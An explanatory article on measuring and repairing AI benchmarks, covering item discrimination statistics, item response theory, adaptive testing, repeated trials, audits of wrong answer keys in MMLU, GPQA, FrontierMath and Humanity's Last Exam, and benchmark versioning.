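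The total scores have to leave out the item being studied, or the item would be partly correlated with itself. On a ten-item test where every answer is a coin flip, each item would have a correlation of about 0.32 with a total that included it.

### One item makes only one cut

Only the strong models answer item A correctly, while all but the weak models answer item B correctly. A right-or-wrong item can divide models into only two groups, so separating three levels takes at least two items. On A and B together, the strong models score 2, the middling ones 1 and the weak ones 0. That total correlates at 0.99 with the rest of the test.

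Partial credit can do the same thing within one question. For the train journey with a connection, a grader could give one point for finding the arrival time at the station (12:15) and another for the final arrival time (14:25). A model that adds times correctly but misreads the second timetable would then score 1 instead of 0.

Repeated trials can also show how well a question separates models. Suppose strong models solve a question nine times in ten, middling models five times and weak models once. A single attempt gives each model only a 1 or a 0, but ten attempts will usually put the three groups in the right order.

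The correlation undervalues an item that separates models near the top or bottom of the range. If only the model at 90 solved an item, r would be 0.50, even though no weaker model beat a stronger one. Yet only that item separates the best model from the next best. A developer who dropped every item below 0.6 would lose the ones that distinguish the leading models, the models people usually most want to compare.

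### MMLU and MMLU-Pro, item by item

Real response matrices are much larger. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a collection of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. The paper uses it to compare 567 items from MMLU with 1,000 from MMLU-Pro. The table groups the items by share of correct responses and gives the average point-biserial correlation for each group.

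| Share of models correct | MMLU items | Average correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

Another 22 MMLU-Pro items have no correlation because every model got the same result on them.

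MMLU-Pro does better in every row, though the difference in the middle row could easily be chance and the last row has only two MMLU items. The average over all items is about 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. More than half of that gap comes from the mix of difficulties, since MMLU-Pro's average would be about 0.33 if its items had the same spread of difficulty as MMLU's.

The two benchmarks also tested different models. The MMLU results cover 66 models from before November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro results cover 72 models from after June 2024. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the models rather than the questions.

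The hardest MMLU items did almost nothing to separate the models from 2023. Fewer than 20% of models chose the keyed answer on these items, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Correct answers were mostly luck, or the models were drawn to a wrong option. Some of the items may be faulty, and others may have been too hard for these models.

MMLU-Pro has the opposite problem, because more than a third of its items were easy for the newer models. Easy items can still separate weak models from the rest, as item B does, but they barely help rank the strongest models.

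The paper also plots how success on single items changes with ability, sorting the models into six equal groups by their scores on the rest of the test. On one MMLU item with a correlation of 0.84, success rises from the weakest groups to the strongest. On two others, with correlations near or below zero, some of the stronger groups do worse than weaker ones. A developer can find such items in minutes and then check them for a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording.

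Outsiders can't do any of this if developers publish only total scores. The paper argues that developers can publish results for each item but hold some items back, restrict access or delay the release, which addresses the usual objection that future models may train on the questions. It also points out that any developer who runs a benchmark has already produced the data, though converting and checking it takes some work.

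### Spread is not the same as precision

Qian and colleagues measure how well a whole benchmark separates models. They divide the standard deviation of the models' scores by the average score, then multiply by the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 points. AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, gets 0.74, while MATH-500, an easier set, gets 0.16.

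Dividing by the average favours hard benchmarks. If three models score 10, 20 and 30% on one test and 70, 80 and 90% on another, the gaps are identical, but the harder test gets four times the separation score. The 2-point threshold is also of little use for AIME, because each year's competition has only 30 questions and two models that differ by a single answer are 3.3 points apart.

A wide spread doesn't guarantee that the models are in the right order. MMLU-Pro has one of the higher separation scores among the 15 benchmarks, at 0.40. But in roughly 8% of comparisons between models in the same family, the smaller model got a question right that the larger one got wrong. On ARC, which has a separation score of only 0.11, the rate was about 1%. Part of this difference arises because such reversals are rare when nearly every model gets nearly every question right.

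### A curve for each item

Items A and B have the same correlation but do different jobs. Item response theory (IRT) captures the difference by giving each item a curve that shows how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Its two-parameter model is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the chance that a model gets the item right.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability, usually on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
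- b is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%.
- a is the item's discrimination, which controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For item A, b lies between the middling and the strong models. For item B, it lies between the weak and the middling ones.

A program estimates all these numbers together by looking for values that make the response matrix likely. Nine models are too few for this. A vertical step fits the results on item A perfectly, so the data alone put no upper limit on a. Programs therefore usually start with assumptions about which values are plausible.

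The curve also shows how much a single answer narrows the estimate of a model's ability, a quantity called information. For the two-parameter model, information equals a²P(1 − P). The table compares an item that separates models fairly weakly (a = 1) with one that separates them strongly (a = 2).

| Model's ability | Chance of success, a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | Chance of success, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 |
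|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the difficulty | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 unit above | 73% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 units above | 88% | 0.10 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 3 units above | 95% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

An item is equally informative at equal distances above and below its difficulty. The sharp item is four times as informative as the blunt one for a model whose ability matches the items' difficulty. From about 1.7 units away, the sharp item is less informative than the blunt one because its result is almost certain in advance.

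Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a standard error of 0.2, a test needs total information of 25. That takes 25 sharp items if they all match the model's ability, but about 350 if they are all two units too easy. With blunt items, it takes 100 if they match and about 240 if they are two units too easy.

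When AI models answer the same items, the two-parameter model in effect weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. One right answer on an item with a = 2 counts as much as four right answers on items with a = 0.5. Two AI models with the same percentage of right answers can therefore have different estimated abilities.

The formula assumes that a very weak model almost never answers correctly, which isn't true of multiple-choice questions because the model can guess. A three-parameter version accounts for guessing by adding a minimum success rate. A four-parameter version also lets the curve level off below 100%, which helps in searching for benchmark errors, the subject of *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

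### Badly spaced difficulties

A test made up entirely of good questions can still reveal little about a particular model if none of them is close to the model's level. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives an example from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six proof problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the problems' difficulty on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the 2025 problems 5, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 50.

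Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the five easier problems but not the hardest, which was rated 50 for difficulty. That was enough for a gold medal, but Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. So the five successes didn't show that AI could solve harder problems than before, and the one failure ruled out only extremely fast progress. A problem similar to the hardest one but moderately easier would have been more useful.

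In the two-parameter model, the spacing of items can greatly affect how much information a test provides. Suppose a test has six sharp items (a = 2), five of them three units below an AI model's ability and one three units above it. The total information is about 0.06. If the six items were spaced one unit apart, with three above the AI model's ability and three below, the total would be about 2, more than 30 times as much.

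The gold medals were evidence of reliability, since each model had one submission and wrote five proofs without logical gaps. But six yes-or-no results couldn't show much about the limit of the models' ability when the problems had such a large gap in difficulty.

Developers can't always fix the spacing by asking people which problems are hard. The problem rated 5 was the easiest for people, but no publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did solve the problem rated 25. Epoch AI explains that the easiest problem depends on spatial intuition, which those models lacked. Developers using an IRT model should therefore estimate difficulty from models' results, not from human ratings.

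### Choosing the items during the test

No fixed set of items suits a very weak model and a very strong one equally well. In education, adaptive tests deal with this by choosing each question in the light of the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply the idea to language models:

1. Fit a two-parameter model to the results of earlier models on a benchmark.
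2. Give the new model a first item, which is the same for every model.
3. Estimate its ability from its answers so far.
4. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until it has answered a set number of items.

The study used 102 models from a public leaderboard to fit the curves for six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. It then tested six other models, with 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. To check validity, it used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. It also measured how much the results varied from one saved version to the next.

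| Method, with 100 items per benchmark | Average error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptively chosen items, IRT ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Scoring by ability accounted for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, and choosing the items accounted for most of the improvement in stability. With 50 chosen items, the average rank error was 8.8, slightly lower than the 9.1 from percentage correct on the full benchmarks. On MMLU, the method beat random selection on both measures with one fiftieth as many items.

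The method also avoided mislabelled questions without checking for them. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. Many mislabelled questions have low discrimination (a), and the method rarely picks them because a question's information depends on a².

Adaptive testing can also get more use out of an almost saturated benchmark. During the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on HellaSwag fluctuated around the same level, but the adaptive test's estimate of its ability kept rising. This is probably because most HellaSwag items had become too easy for the model, while the adaptive test kept selecting hard ones.

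The benefit depends on up-to-date curves. Any item that none of the 102 models solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A model better than all 102 would soon reach those items, and the method couldn't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly. Their evidence comes from fairly small open models during training, so it doesn't show how well the method would rank finished models from the leading companies.

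### Easy items and repeated trials

By the same reasoning, one attempt at an easy item provides little information about a leading model, but many attempts can provide much more. The table assumes that a model's attempts are independent.

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 100% | 96% |
| 97% | almost 100% | 89% |
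| 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% |

Suppose two models answer an item correctly 99% and 97% of the time. Requiring a correct answer on every repeated attempt widens the gap between their scores from 2 points to more than 7, while requiring only one correct answer makes their scores nearly the same.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this principle at Google DeepMind. It has 544 simple prompts in groups of four related tasks. One task shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

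To pass a group on the strict measure, a model has to answer all the variants correctly across repeated attempts. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% on the lenient measure, which tests only whether a model can succeed, and between 18.6% and 92.4% on the strict measure. The strict measure therefore separated the models widely using the same easy items that were almost useless for comparing them on the lenient measure.

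Strict scores separate even the top five models, which were right on 96 to 98% of single attempts but had strict scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the lenient measure, so they seem to fail through occasional lapses, not because they can't do the tasks. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to run a model unsupervised. With 136 groups, a strict score near 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences among the five could be due to chance.

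Repeated trials help less when a model's mistakes are consistent. If a model always fails the same 3% of items and always passes the others, it scores 97% on every measure in the table. Running the same items again reveals nothing new, but testing variants of them might.

The prompts aren't a representative sample of everyday tasks, which limits what the rankings mean. Each original prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. This filter is much milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, but the prompts also had to have "shock value", meaning that failure would look absurd in such a capable model.

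Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's prompts include an image. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and the most common are misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on how reliably a model reads images. Someone choosing a model to process text should look at scores on the text prompts separately.

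### Few models, and related ones

Discrimination statistics are unreliable when they are computed from only a few models. If three of nine models solve an item by luck, there is a 1 in 84 chance that they will be the three strong ones. Among 1,000 such items, about 12 would appear to discriminate as well as item A. The correlation for an item solved by luck typically differs from zero by about 0.35 with nine models and about 0.12 with 72.

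Those figures assume the models are independent, but many share training data or come from the same company. Hofmann and colleagues therefore left fine-tuned and merged models out of their curves, along with relatives of the six models they were testing.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tests how much the choice of models affects item discrimination on MMLU-Pro, using 122 models from 17 developers. Leaving out any one developer hardly changed which items discriminated best. Even without OpenAI's 21 models, the discrimination values had a correlation of 0.988 with the originals. But when the researchers repeatedly drew 72 models at random, the 90% range for a single item's discrimination was about 0.23 wide on average, so an item measured at 0.20 could plausibly be from about 0.09 to 0.31. The ranking is stable enough to decide which items to read first,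 but too rough to justify deleting an item for falling just below a cutoff. The check also can't remove the effects of anything the developers have in common, such as training data from the same websites.

A question's discrimination also depends on the range of ability among the models tested. If only the three strong models had taken the test, item A would have had no correlation, like item C.

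Selecting items for high discrimination can exaggerate the differences between models. Qian and colleagues used their quality measures to keep 35% of the items in their benchmarks. Across three subject areas, the strongest model's average rose from 69.1% to 92.3% and the weakest model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. The gap between the same two models grew from about 41 points to 77 because the selection had removed many of the items on which weaker models did well. The ranking of the models hardly changed. A shorter test like this may be an efficient way to rank models, but its scores don't indicate how well the models would do on ordinary questions of that type.

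### More than one ability, or the wrong one

A two-parameter item response model places every AI model on a single scale of ability. Suppose a test has 90 algebra questions and 10 good history questions. The history questions will probably correlate weakly with the rest of the test, because the rest is mostly algebra. Dropping them would raise the average discrimination but leave the test with no history questions. A developer should therefore calculate discrimination within each subject before removing any questions.

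Hofmann and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to put all six benchmarks on one scale. During training, a model called Amber got worse at TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. But its estimated ability went up, because the combined scale gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. The team went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

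Subject labels don't always match the abilities that separate models. The item-level data paper looked for groups of MMLU-Pro items that models tend to get right or wrong together. The four main groups seemed to reflect different ways of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall, more than subjects like physics and psychology. This interpretation is tentative because GPT-5 generated the initial labels for the groups and people then revised them.

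An item can also discriminate well because of an ability that nobody meant to test. The same paper examined a basic deduction task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning exercises. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. The items should all test the same reasoning, but they split into groups according to the animal in the answer. Of the 332 items whose answer was "wolf", 326 fell into one group, and all 240 whose answer was "sheep" fell into another. Success seems to have depended partly on which animals a model tended to name as frightening.

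If the answer to most questions in a test is "wolf", models that tend to answer "wolf" would score well on each of those questions and on the rest of the test. Those questions could then all have high point-biserial correlations, even though the test was measuring the habit of answering "wolf". Cues in the options or memorised answers can have the same effect, and BenchMarker found that some flawed questions separate models slightly better than sound ones.

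The developer should therefore read some of the items with the highest discrimination, as well as those with the lowest, and check what it takes to answer them. For the animal questions, the developer could replace the animals with invented names and run the same models again. If the items no longer separate the models, the original questions weren't measuring deduction.

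## Finding and repairing bad questions after release

Once a benchmark is public, dozens of models answer it, and their answers can reveal faults that reviewers missed. If weak models match the answer key on an item more often than strong models do, as on item D in the nine-model example, the key may be wrong. A developer who can't afford to have experts recheck thousands of items can sort them by how suspicious the answers look and check the most suspicious first.

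### The four-parameter audit

Sander Land and Daniel Bikel, of the AI company Writer, did this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks have factual multiple-choice questions: GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model reads two or more replies to a request and picks the best one.

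Their method adds a lower limit, c, and an upper limit, d, to the two-parameter curve:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a work as before. The new parameters are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d, the chance that an extremely strong model does. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, so d should be close to 0.

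Ranking the items by their estimated d works fairly well, but 12,357 of the estimates are above 0.999, which makes those items almost impossible to put in order. The estimates can also mislead. One item with a wrong key got a d of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore compared two curves for each item:

1. Estimate every model's ability, using the 16,300 items on which success broadly goes with success on similar items.
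2. Keep those abilities fixed and fit the item's curve with d = 1, so that the chance of matching the key can only rise with ability.
3. Fit it again with d = 0, so that the chance can only fall.
4. Subtract the first curve's average log-likelihood from the second's.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the models' actual answers under a given curve, so a value nearer zero means a better fit. On item D, which only the three weak models got right, a falling curve fits almost perfectly, and its average log-likelihood is close to 0. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at one third, with an average of −0.64. Subtracting the second average from the first gives +0.64, a strong sign of a wrong key. The difference is −0.64 for item A, which only the strong models got right, and about zero for item E.

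Real items are less clear-cut. One request is for a JavaScript function that returns two counts, but the reply marked as correct returns only the second. The item's difference is 0.385.

The difference was positive for 874 items. Among the 200 highest, 95% had wrong answer keys, excluding items that were a matter of taste. Counting how many of the ten strongest models missed each item did nearly as well, with 91.5%, so a developer can get most of the benefit without fitting curves. The method also works with fewer models. Among the top 100 items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57 and 85% with 15.

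Those percentages depend on a model's judgments, because some 20,000 items were too many to recheck by hand. GPT-5.4 was given each item along with the reasoning of up to three models on each side, and it classified the key as right, wrong or a matter of taste. Land and Bikel read the most suspicious items themselves, except those from GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked a key as right when the choice was a matter of taste. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of items, but other models may make the same mistakes.

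The audit also misses a little under half of the doubtful items, going by GPT-5.4's labels. GPT-5.4 labeled 81% of the 874 flagged items (about 710) as wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,300 others (about 550).

### What was wrong with the flagged items

Mechanical rules for choosing the key caused most of the errors. RM-Bench, one of the preference benchmarks, pairs a correct reply with one that has a planted mistake. In its hardest version, the correct reply is very short and the flawed one is long and neatly formatted, to test whether models prefer style to substance. But some of the short replies are useless. In one item, the user requests a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common, and the reply marked correct is a single sentence that restates the request. The other reply contains a working program. The method flagged 32% of the chat items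 in this version.

Other items inherited their errors. A GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but GSM8K's key is 150. The multiple-choice version copied the key and doesn't include 240 among its options. Similarly, a textbook problem about prey dropped by a hawk has the answer 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro turned it into a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key, and JudgeBench then copied the wrong key. Correcting one benchmark therefore doesn't correct its copies, and developers who reuse questions should check the keys again.

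A third group of questions had no single best answer. In one, two options give the same formula and differ only by a space in its code. In another, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs twice as much as the first, or $105 if the price doubles each hour.

A hard question can be flagged even if it is sound and its key is correct. If weak models guess and stronger ones all choose the same tempting wrong answer, success falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel suspect this explains the six GPQA Diamond items their method flagged, although they didn't have specialists check the items.

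The method also can't score an item that every model answers the same way. Land and Bikel read the 27 items that every model got wrong except the specialised reward models, which score replies, usually to help train other models. They judged that 22 of the items had wrong answer keys and that the other five were a matter of taste.

### Correlations and a judge model

Fantastic Bugs, a Stanford AI Lab project, used simpler statistics to look for faulty questions. If the total score is a fair summary of ability, models that get one question right should be at least as likely as others to get any other question right. No two questions should then be negatively correlated, and each should correlate positively with the total score. The team flags questions that break these rules. A judge model can then assess each flagged question using its text, the answer key and several models' replies, and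 human experts review the assessment.

The team tried this on nine benchmarks, and experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each. They confirmed that 84% of these items were flawed in the benchmark where the method worked best. This figure isn't comparable with the 95% above, because people made the decisions and the other eight benchmarks had lower rates. No single statistic found all the faults in GSM8K, and each found different ones.

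Reading the replies matters because the grader may be at fault, for example by rejecting "$4.00" when the answer key has "4". When people checked the first 100 GSM8K questions on one public leaderboard, they found about 30 invalid items, about 28 of them due to grading faults. The judge model flagged these with 98% precision. Other faults took local knowledge to find. In a Thai exam benchmark, a native speaker noticed that text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as three.

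### FrontierMath's second version

Statistics can only suggest which questions to examine. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of the problems themselves had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that people would check the flagged problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
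|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Of the 350 FrontierMath problems, 147 (42%) had errors, far more than earlier estimates. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the estimate at the benchmark's release as 7%, and uses 10% as a cautious figure. Few people could redo a problem that takes a specialist days, which may be why the errors went unnoticed until models were strong enough to help find them.

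The low estimate of errors affected what people concluded about the models. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI guessed that repeated attempts would raise this to no more than 70%, allowed 10% for errors, and inferred that the other 20% were probably too hard for the models. But 43% of the problems in those tiers had errors, which leaves 57% without any. The two 57% figures match partly by coincidence, since a model can sometimes solve a faulty problem. Even so, errors in the problems probably explain much of the models' apparent limit.

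Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. This was a warning sign at the time, because the problems could have been very hard or their answer keys could have been wrong.

Mantell and Stewart report that model rankings stayed similar after the corrections and that all scores rose. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

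GPT-5.5's scores allow a rough comparison of Tier 4 before and after the corrections. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 35.4% on the old version, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% on the new one. The corrections can't explain the whole increase. On the old version, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it solved those 17 again and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of the 41 that remain, or 71%. The rest of the increase must come from chance or from differences in how the two tests were run.

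### Revising Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse's audit had cast doubt on many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba then reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, while several models made eight attempts at the question to show where their answers differed from the key. Internal experts made the final decision and passed 668 questions unchanged.

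For items that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that kept what each question was meant to test. The team also used models to generate further repairs, and an internal expert chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 items were uncertain, and the team published them separately.

One revised question is about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the larger model should accept the proposals if both are the same model. The old answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The new answer is exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. An engineer could still defend the old answer, so the question should specify exact arithmetic.

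The table gives scores on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only items whose question or key changed.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
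| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 on the changed items. Gemini's overall gain of 7.8 points is about 26% of its 29.9-point gain on the changed items, so roughly a quarter of the questions had a change that could affect the score. The 1,143 revised items are 46% of the benchmark, but many were revised only to fix a faulty solution, which the grader doesn't use.

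Grok 4.1 got 43% of the changed items right after the repair, but the table implies that it got only about 24% of the unchanged ones right. The gap may exist because the changed questions passed HLE's model filter due to wrong keys rather than because they were hard. Some of the repairs may also have moved keys towards the answers that models tend to give.

### What wrong keys do to a score

If 8% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores about 92%. It can go higher only by giving wrong answers that match wrong keys, or by guessing the author's intention on ambiguous items. In general, with a share f of flawed items,

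score = (1 − f) × accuracy on sound items + f × rate of matching the key on flawed ones

If 8% of a benchmark's items are flawed, a score of 93% could come from a perfect model that matched the key by luck on an eighth of the flawed items, or from a model that answered 92.4% of the sound items correctly and had memorised the keys to all the flawed ones.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al.) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older benchmark, contain an error, so a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. Leading models scored over 90% by the start of 2025, which left little to measure. The errors are unevenly spread. Of the virology questions examined, 57% were faulty, so an MMLU virology score means very little.

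GPQA Diamond seems to be in better shape. The least favourable estimate for the full GPQA set was that 26% of the questions might be bad. If that were also true of Diamond, 51 of its 198 questions would be bad. A model that answered every sound question correctly and matched the answer key on a quarter of the bad ones by luck would then score about 81%. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which is 182 right answers. Even if the model got all 147 sound questions right, it would have had to match the key on at least 35 of the 51 bad ones. Models may be good at predicting wrong keys, but it is more likely that Diamond has far fewer than 51 bad questions.

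The re-check marked seven questions as unreliable, which puts the ceiling at 96.5%. If Gemini missed all seven, they account for almost half of its 16 errors. Two models that score 92% and 94% differ by only four questions, so anyone comparing them should read those four before claiming that one model knows more science.

### Do errors matter if the ranking holds?

Some researchers think errors like these do little harm. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are good at ranking models, though their scores are much less reliable. Results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, support this view. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but their ranking barely changed.

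Hardt also has a mathematical argument for tolerating errors. In *Don't Label Twice* (2024), Dorner and Hardt prove that the best way to find the better of two classifiers with a fixed budget for noisy labels is to label more examples once each, rather than label fewer examples several times and take a majority vote. A benchmark developer who only wants a ranking might also do better to write more questions than to recheck the old ones.

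The corrections to FrontierMath and HLE are mostly consistent with this. On HLE as a whole, the seven models stayed in the same order, except that two were no longer tied. As in the GPQA example, flawed items that affect every model equally narrow the gaps between models but don't change their order.

But flawed questions don't always affect models equally. Stanford AI Lab found that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the team removed the flawed items, and the second-highest afterwards. Most of GSM8K's faults were in the grading, so the model probably wrote its answers in a form the grader rejected. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the grader would have rejected those answers too. GPT-5.2 also moved from third to first on the changed HLE items. Tolerating errors is reasonable when they are random and the gaps between models' scores are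 wide, but hard to justify when a grader penalises a habit that only some models have.

Other uses depend on the score itself. Epoch AI had projected that models would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. That forecast looked too optimistic when GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on the old Tiers 1–3, and too cautious when Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version in June. A company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised needs to know whether the model fails one time in twelve or one in a hundred. And a rule that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches 80% on a test might never take effect if a quarter of the answer keys were wrong.

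### How repairs can favour the models

An audit that starts from disagreements between models and answer keys can fix real errors and still bias the benchmark. Suppose a group of similar models all give the same answers to 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong keys. Of those 50, the models answer 40 correctly and give the same wrong answer as the key on the other 10. They also get 60 of the correctly keyed items wrong. Reviewers look at the 100 disagreements, fix all 40 wrong keys, and mistakenly change 6 of the 60 correct keys to match the models' answers.

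| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models' score | 90.0% | 94.6% |
| Share of the models' answers that are really right | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong keys | 50 | 16 |
| Wrong keys that match the models' answers | 10 | 16 |

The audit removed two thirds of the wrong keys, so the benchmark is better overall. But its scores now overstate the models' ability, because all 16 remaining errors count in their favour. A new model that answers those items correctly is marked wrong on all of them. The reviewers also changed the correct keys to six hard questions, which were among the most valuable because only a better model would get them right.

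The risk grows when a model also judges the disputes. GPT-5.4's labels in the four-parameter audit are useful for measuring how well the method ranks items, but a developer who replaced answer keys based on those labels would be letting models set the answers they are graded against. Partly for this reason, Land and Bikel treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

The developer can show reviewers the key and the models' answer unlabeled and in random order. Reviewers should change a key only if they can give a derivation or a source that doesn't depend on a model. The developer can also hide some sound items in the list, each with a persuasive wrong answer from a model, and count how often reviewers accept the wrong answer. The developer should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree with the key. In the example, this is the only way to find the 10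 errors that the models and the key share.

### Correcting, dropping and versioning

What to do with a bad item depends on the fault and on whether the old answers are still usable.

| Fault | What to do with the item | What to do with old scores |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects right answers | Fix the grader | Regrade the saved answers |
| The key is wrong but the question is clear | Correct the key | Regrade the saved answers |
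| The wording is wrong or incomplete | Correct the wording and recheck the key | Run the models again on that item |
| The question has no settled answer | Drop it | Recalculate without it |
| Experts can't tell whether the key is right | Move it to an unscored set | Recalculate without it |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two of these repairs from January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty statement, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch AI ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%, and two models solved it. Epoch AI then adjusted the scores and changed the version number from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4.

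Skipping the weaker models saves money and can lower each one's score by at most one problem in 48, or about 2 points. In a larger repair, skipping them would be unfair, because the faults may have caused their low scores.

Changes to the test conditions also need a new version. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process by a factor of ten because more and more models were reaching it. It called the result version 1.1.0 and reran a selection of strong, recent models. A developer should rerun at least a few older models after any large change. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of a rise in scores comes from better models. A chart comparing GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score on an older version with Fable 5's on a newer one would show a gain of more than 50 points, but the gap on the same version is about 13.

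The developer should set the rules for repairs before seeing how each repair affects the ranking, and keep old versions available with a list of changes. Developers who copied questions into other benchmarks can also use the list to find which ones need correcting.

### Leaked and outgrown questions

A correct question can stop measuring capability if its answer gets into training data. One way to check for this is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen and questions it couldn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its solutions, but Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared set and 42% of the held-out set in Tiers 1–3. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared set and 55% of the held-out set. Neither difference was statistically significant.

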